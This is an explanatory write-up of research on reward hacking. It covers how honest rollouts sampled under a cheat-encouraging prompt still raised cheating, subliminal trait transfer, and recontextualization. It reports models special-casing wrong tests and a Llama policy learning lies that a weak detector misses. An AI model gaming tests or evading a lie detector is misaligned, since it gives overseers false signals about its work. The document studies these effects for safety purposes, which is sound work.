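To build the dataset, they drew ten rollouts per problem and used a judge to label the ones that cheated. They then picked one honest rollout at random for each problem, as Azarbal confirmed in a comment. After further filtering and manual review, 146 examples remained.

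Drawing ten rollouts per problem keeps many problems in the dataset on which the policy usually cheats. If the policy cheats 90% of the time on a problem, a single rollout has a 10% chance of being honest, but ten rollouts have a 65% chance of including at least one honest one.

### The same answers under two prompts

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers in two ways. Standard training kept the encouraging system prompt in each example. The other version removed it, leaving only the problem and an honest solution. They then measured cheating on held-out problems of the same kind, with and without the encouraging prompt.

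Standard training lowered the cheating rate. Removing the prompt raised it significantly above the rate before training. Azarbal and colleagues also trained on a dataset made up entirely of cheating answers:

| Training answers | Encouraging prompt kept | Encouraging prompt removed |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | Less cheating than before training | More cheating than before training |
| All cheating | Slightly more than honest answers with the prompt removed | The most cheating |

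The best-of-n formulas help explain why the prompt matters. Let c be the prompt used for sampling, c′ the prompt used for training, and q the chance that a rollout sampled under c is honest. A randomly chosen honest rollout y then appears in the dataset with probability π(y | x, c)/q. Compared with the policy's own probability of y under the training prompt, the log-ratio is

$$\log\frac{1}{q} + \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x, c)}{\pi(y \mid x, c')}$$

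If the two prompts are the same, the second term is zero, and the dataset favours every honest rollout equally, by log(1/0.72) = 0.33 nats at a cheating rate of 28%. If the developer removes the encouraging prompt, the second term favours the honest rollouts that it made more likely. A rollout that is twice as likely with the prompt as without it gets an extra 0.69 nats. The filter controls which final answers the policy is trained on, but the sampling prompt still affects the rest of the text.

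### Honest answers that discuss cheating

The reasoning in the dataset shows some of this influence. A judge found that 50% of the honest examples mentioned test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In the problem about the smallest of three numbers, the reasoning included a possible condition to work around the wrong test, but the final function was correct. In another example, the reasoning included a plan to return the first of three numbers in certain cases to satisfy a wrong test, but the code correctly returned the largest.

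Training on such examples has two opposing effects. The policy learns to think about passing the tests more often than it would without the encouraging prompt, and also to answer honestly after doing so. Some invented numbers show how the balance can go either way. Suppose the policy cheats only after reasoning about how to pass the tests, and that training lowers its chance of cheating after such reasoning from 50% to 25%. With the encouraging prompt, 56% of its rollouts contain such reasoning, so 28% cheat. Dropping the cheats leaves 28 rollouts with the reasoning out of every 72, or 39%. Assume the policy learns to reproduce that share:

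| Policy and training prompt | Reasons about passing tests: before → after | Cheats: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging prompt kept | 56% → 39% | 28% → 10% |
| Encouraging prompt removed | 10% → 39% | 5% → 10% |
| Prompt removed, policy that already cheats often | 80% → 39% | 40% → 10% |

The last row corresponds to an experiment in which the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers with the prompt removed. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high cheating rates, cheated less. Still, all of the models cheated more after this training than after standard training on the same answers.

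### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up a trait from another model's outputs when they have no visible connection to the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. In the main experiments of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model with a trait such as a preference for owls wrote only number sequences, and a student trained on them acquired the trait.

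The encouraging prompt could work this way, leaving traces in the honest answers that no reader would notice. *Subliminal Learning*, an earlier summary of the research, describes the effect as limited to teachers and students that share a base model. Best-of-n data meets that condition whenever a developer samples from the policy to be trained. Sharing a base model may explain why the increase was largest for GPT-4o-mini, which trained on its own answers. But the same answers raised cheating in the other models relative to standard training, so Azarbal and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was not the whole cause.

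Later research makes this argument less decisive. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports the idea that transfer is mostly specific to one model. It treats a trait as a direction in the model's internal activations and finds that adding this direction helps predict the same model's outputs more reliably than another model's. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which ordinary language carried a trait between different architectures. It notes that the use of number sequences may be one reason earlier attempts across models mostly failed. The coding answers contain ordinary language, so some of the transfer to other models could still be subliminal.

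*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a tendency to cheat in an agent's environment can also transfer subliminally, although the effect was sensitive to the exact set-up.

### Objections to the experiment

**Imperfect labels.** One reader suggested that the judge had missed some cheats. Azarbal replied that the dataset was small enough for the researchers to read much of it by hand, with extra attention to examples containing words such as "test" or "incorrect". They found and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge because the policy picked either an honest or a special-cased solution. However, the labels were perfect only for final answers, since nobody had filtered the reasoning.

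The researchers stressed that the training and test problems came from the same distribution. Another reader pointed out that the responses did not, because the filter removes cheating responses during training but not during testing. That is true of any filtered dataset, including the one used for standard training, and standard training lowered cheating.

A related suggestion was that filtering discards the problems on which the policy readily cheats. On the remaining problems, talking about cheating may be the closest the policy gets to it, so the data would still favour a cheating attitude. Azarbal answered that drawing ten rollouts had kept many of these problems in the dataset.

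The post says that training on honest answers, with the prompt that encouraged cheating removed, produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on cheating answers. A reader rightly called this comparison misleading, because ordinary training kept that prompt and so partly taught the policy to cheat when told to. With the prompt removed in both cases, cheating answers had the stronger effect, so the content of the answers still mattered. The comparison between the two versions of honest training doesn't have this problem, because only the prompt differs.

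The experiments did not include training on the code without the reasoning, which would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning. Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable, and predicted that halving the share of traces that mention tests would shrink the effect by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and by 70% for the other models. In a later comment, Azarbal wrote that suspicious reasoning and subliminal learning probably both contributed. One proposed test would have a different model rewrite the reasoning while leaving the code unchanged.

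The evidence comes from one coding task and its multiple-choice variant. The researchers think this mechanism almost certainly does not explain why leading models cheat today. But they warn that training that makes a model reason more about cheating could make it cheat more, however well the verifier detects cheats.

### Reversing the two prompts

If sampling under the worse prompt teaches bad habits, sampling under the better one might teach good habits. The same researchers and six co-authors tested this later in 2025, in a method they call recontextualization:

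1. Sample rollouts under a prompt that discourages the unwanted behaviour, for example by asking the policy to be honest.
2. Score the rollouts with the usual verifier, flaws included.
3. Train on the selected rollouts under a prompt that tolerates or requests the unwanted behaviour.

A neutral prompt can replace either prompt, as long as the training prompt is still the more permissive one. The second term in the formula above now favours responses typical of the stricter prompt. Inoculation prompting also trains under a permissive prompt, but when a developer uses it online, the policy samples under that prompt too. Azarbal thinks this partly offsets the benefit by making bad responses more common in the data.

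Two of the tests used best-of-n selection with GPT-4.1-mini. In one, each task included a measure that was easy to game, such as a keyword count. The verifier ranked 50 rollouts by that measure, and the policy trained on the highest-ranked one. Another judge then scored the trained policy's cheating from 0 to 10. Prompts that discouraged the exploit during sampling and encouraged it during training lowered this score by 0.34 points compared with the untrained model. Using the same prompt at both stages raised the score, even when that prompt discouraged cheating. Encouraging the exploit only during sampling raised it by 1.3 to 1.85 points.

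A general request in the training prompt to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than a description of the specific trick, while irrelevant prompts did not help. A developer may therefore not need to know in advance exactly how the policy will game the verifier.

The other test used Python problems with three visible tests, the first of which was always wrong. This time, the verifier counted passed tests, so it favoured cheating solutions. Standard training raised the cheating rate to as much as 33%. When the researchers instead asked for general solutions during sampling and for passing the tests at any cost during training, about 11% of solutions cheated and over 53% were correct. Training with the prompts in this order thus improved results despite the flawed verifier, whereas training on honest labels with the prompts in the opposite order had made GPT-4o-mini cheat more.

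The results in online reinforcement learning are harder to interpret. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward model that favoured lies if a weak lie detector missed them. Standard training raised the deception rate by up to 48.6 percentage points, while sampling under an honesty prompt and training under a neutral one lowered it by 1.7 points. They later found that random prompts gave comparable results. The mismatch between sampling and training prompts had pushed many rollouts outside GRPO's clipping range, so these no longer contributed to the update. Much of the benefit may have come from this weaker training rather than from the prompts' content.

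Recontextualization can do worse than standard training when the verifier is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, standard training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization reduced it only to 6.0%. Recontextualization can also teach the policy to ignore instructions, because many training examples pair a request to misbehave with a response that doesn't follow it. In one lie-detector run with recontextualization, accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 68% to about 51%, while it stayed near 65% in the runs with standard training.

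### Recording the prompt and checking the reasoning

A developer who stores only the training prompt and the selected response can't detect this kind of mismatch later, so each example should also include the full prompt that produced the response, with the system prompt and any hints. Sometimes the mismatch is deliberate, as in STaR and PACE, which leave the hinted answer out of the training prompt. By the same formula, this omission favours solutions typical of a writer who already knows the answer.

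The trained policy also needs testing under more than one prompt. Vo and colleagues passed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each a fresh copy of the model trained only on its predecessor's number sequences. The last generation still mentioned owls in 21.1% of its answers under the default system prompt it had trained with. Without that prompt it never mentioned them, so a test of its answers would have missed the trait, even though its internal activations still showed it.

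Checking the reasoning can be part of best-of-n selection. Azarbal suggested choosing, among the ten rollouts, an honest one that doesn't mention the tests. If 72% of rollouts are honest and half of those qualify, ten rollouts include a suitable one 99% of the time. On a problem where only one rollout in a hundred qualifies, the chance is about 10%, so the stricter rule would remove many of the problems on which the policy is most likely to cheat. Applying the rule over several rounds could also favour rollouts in which reasoning about cheating occurs but isn't written down.
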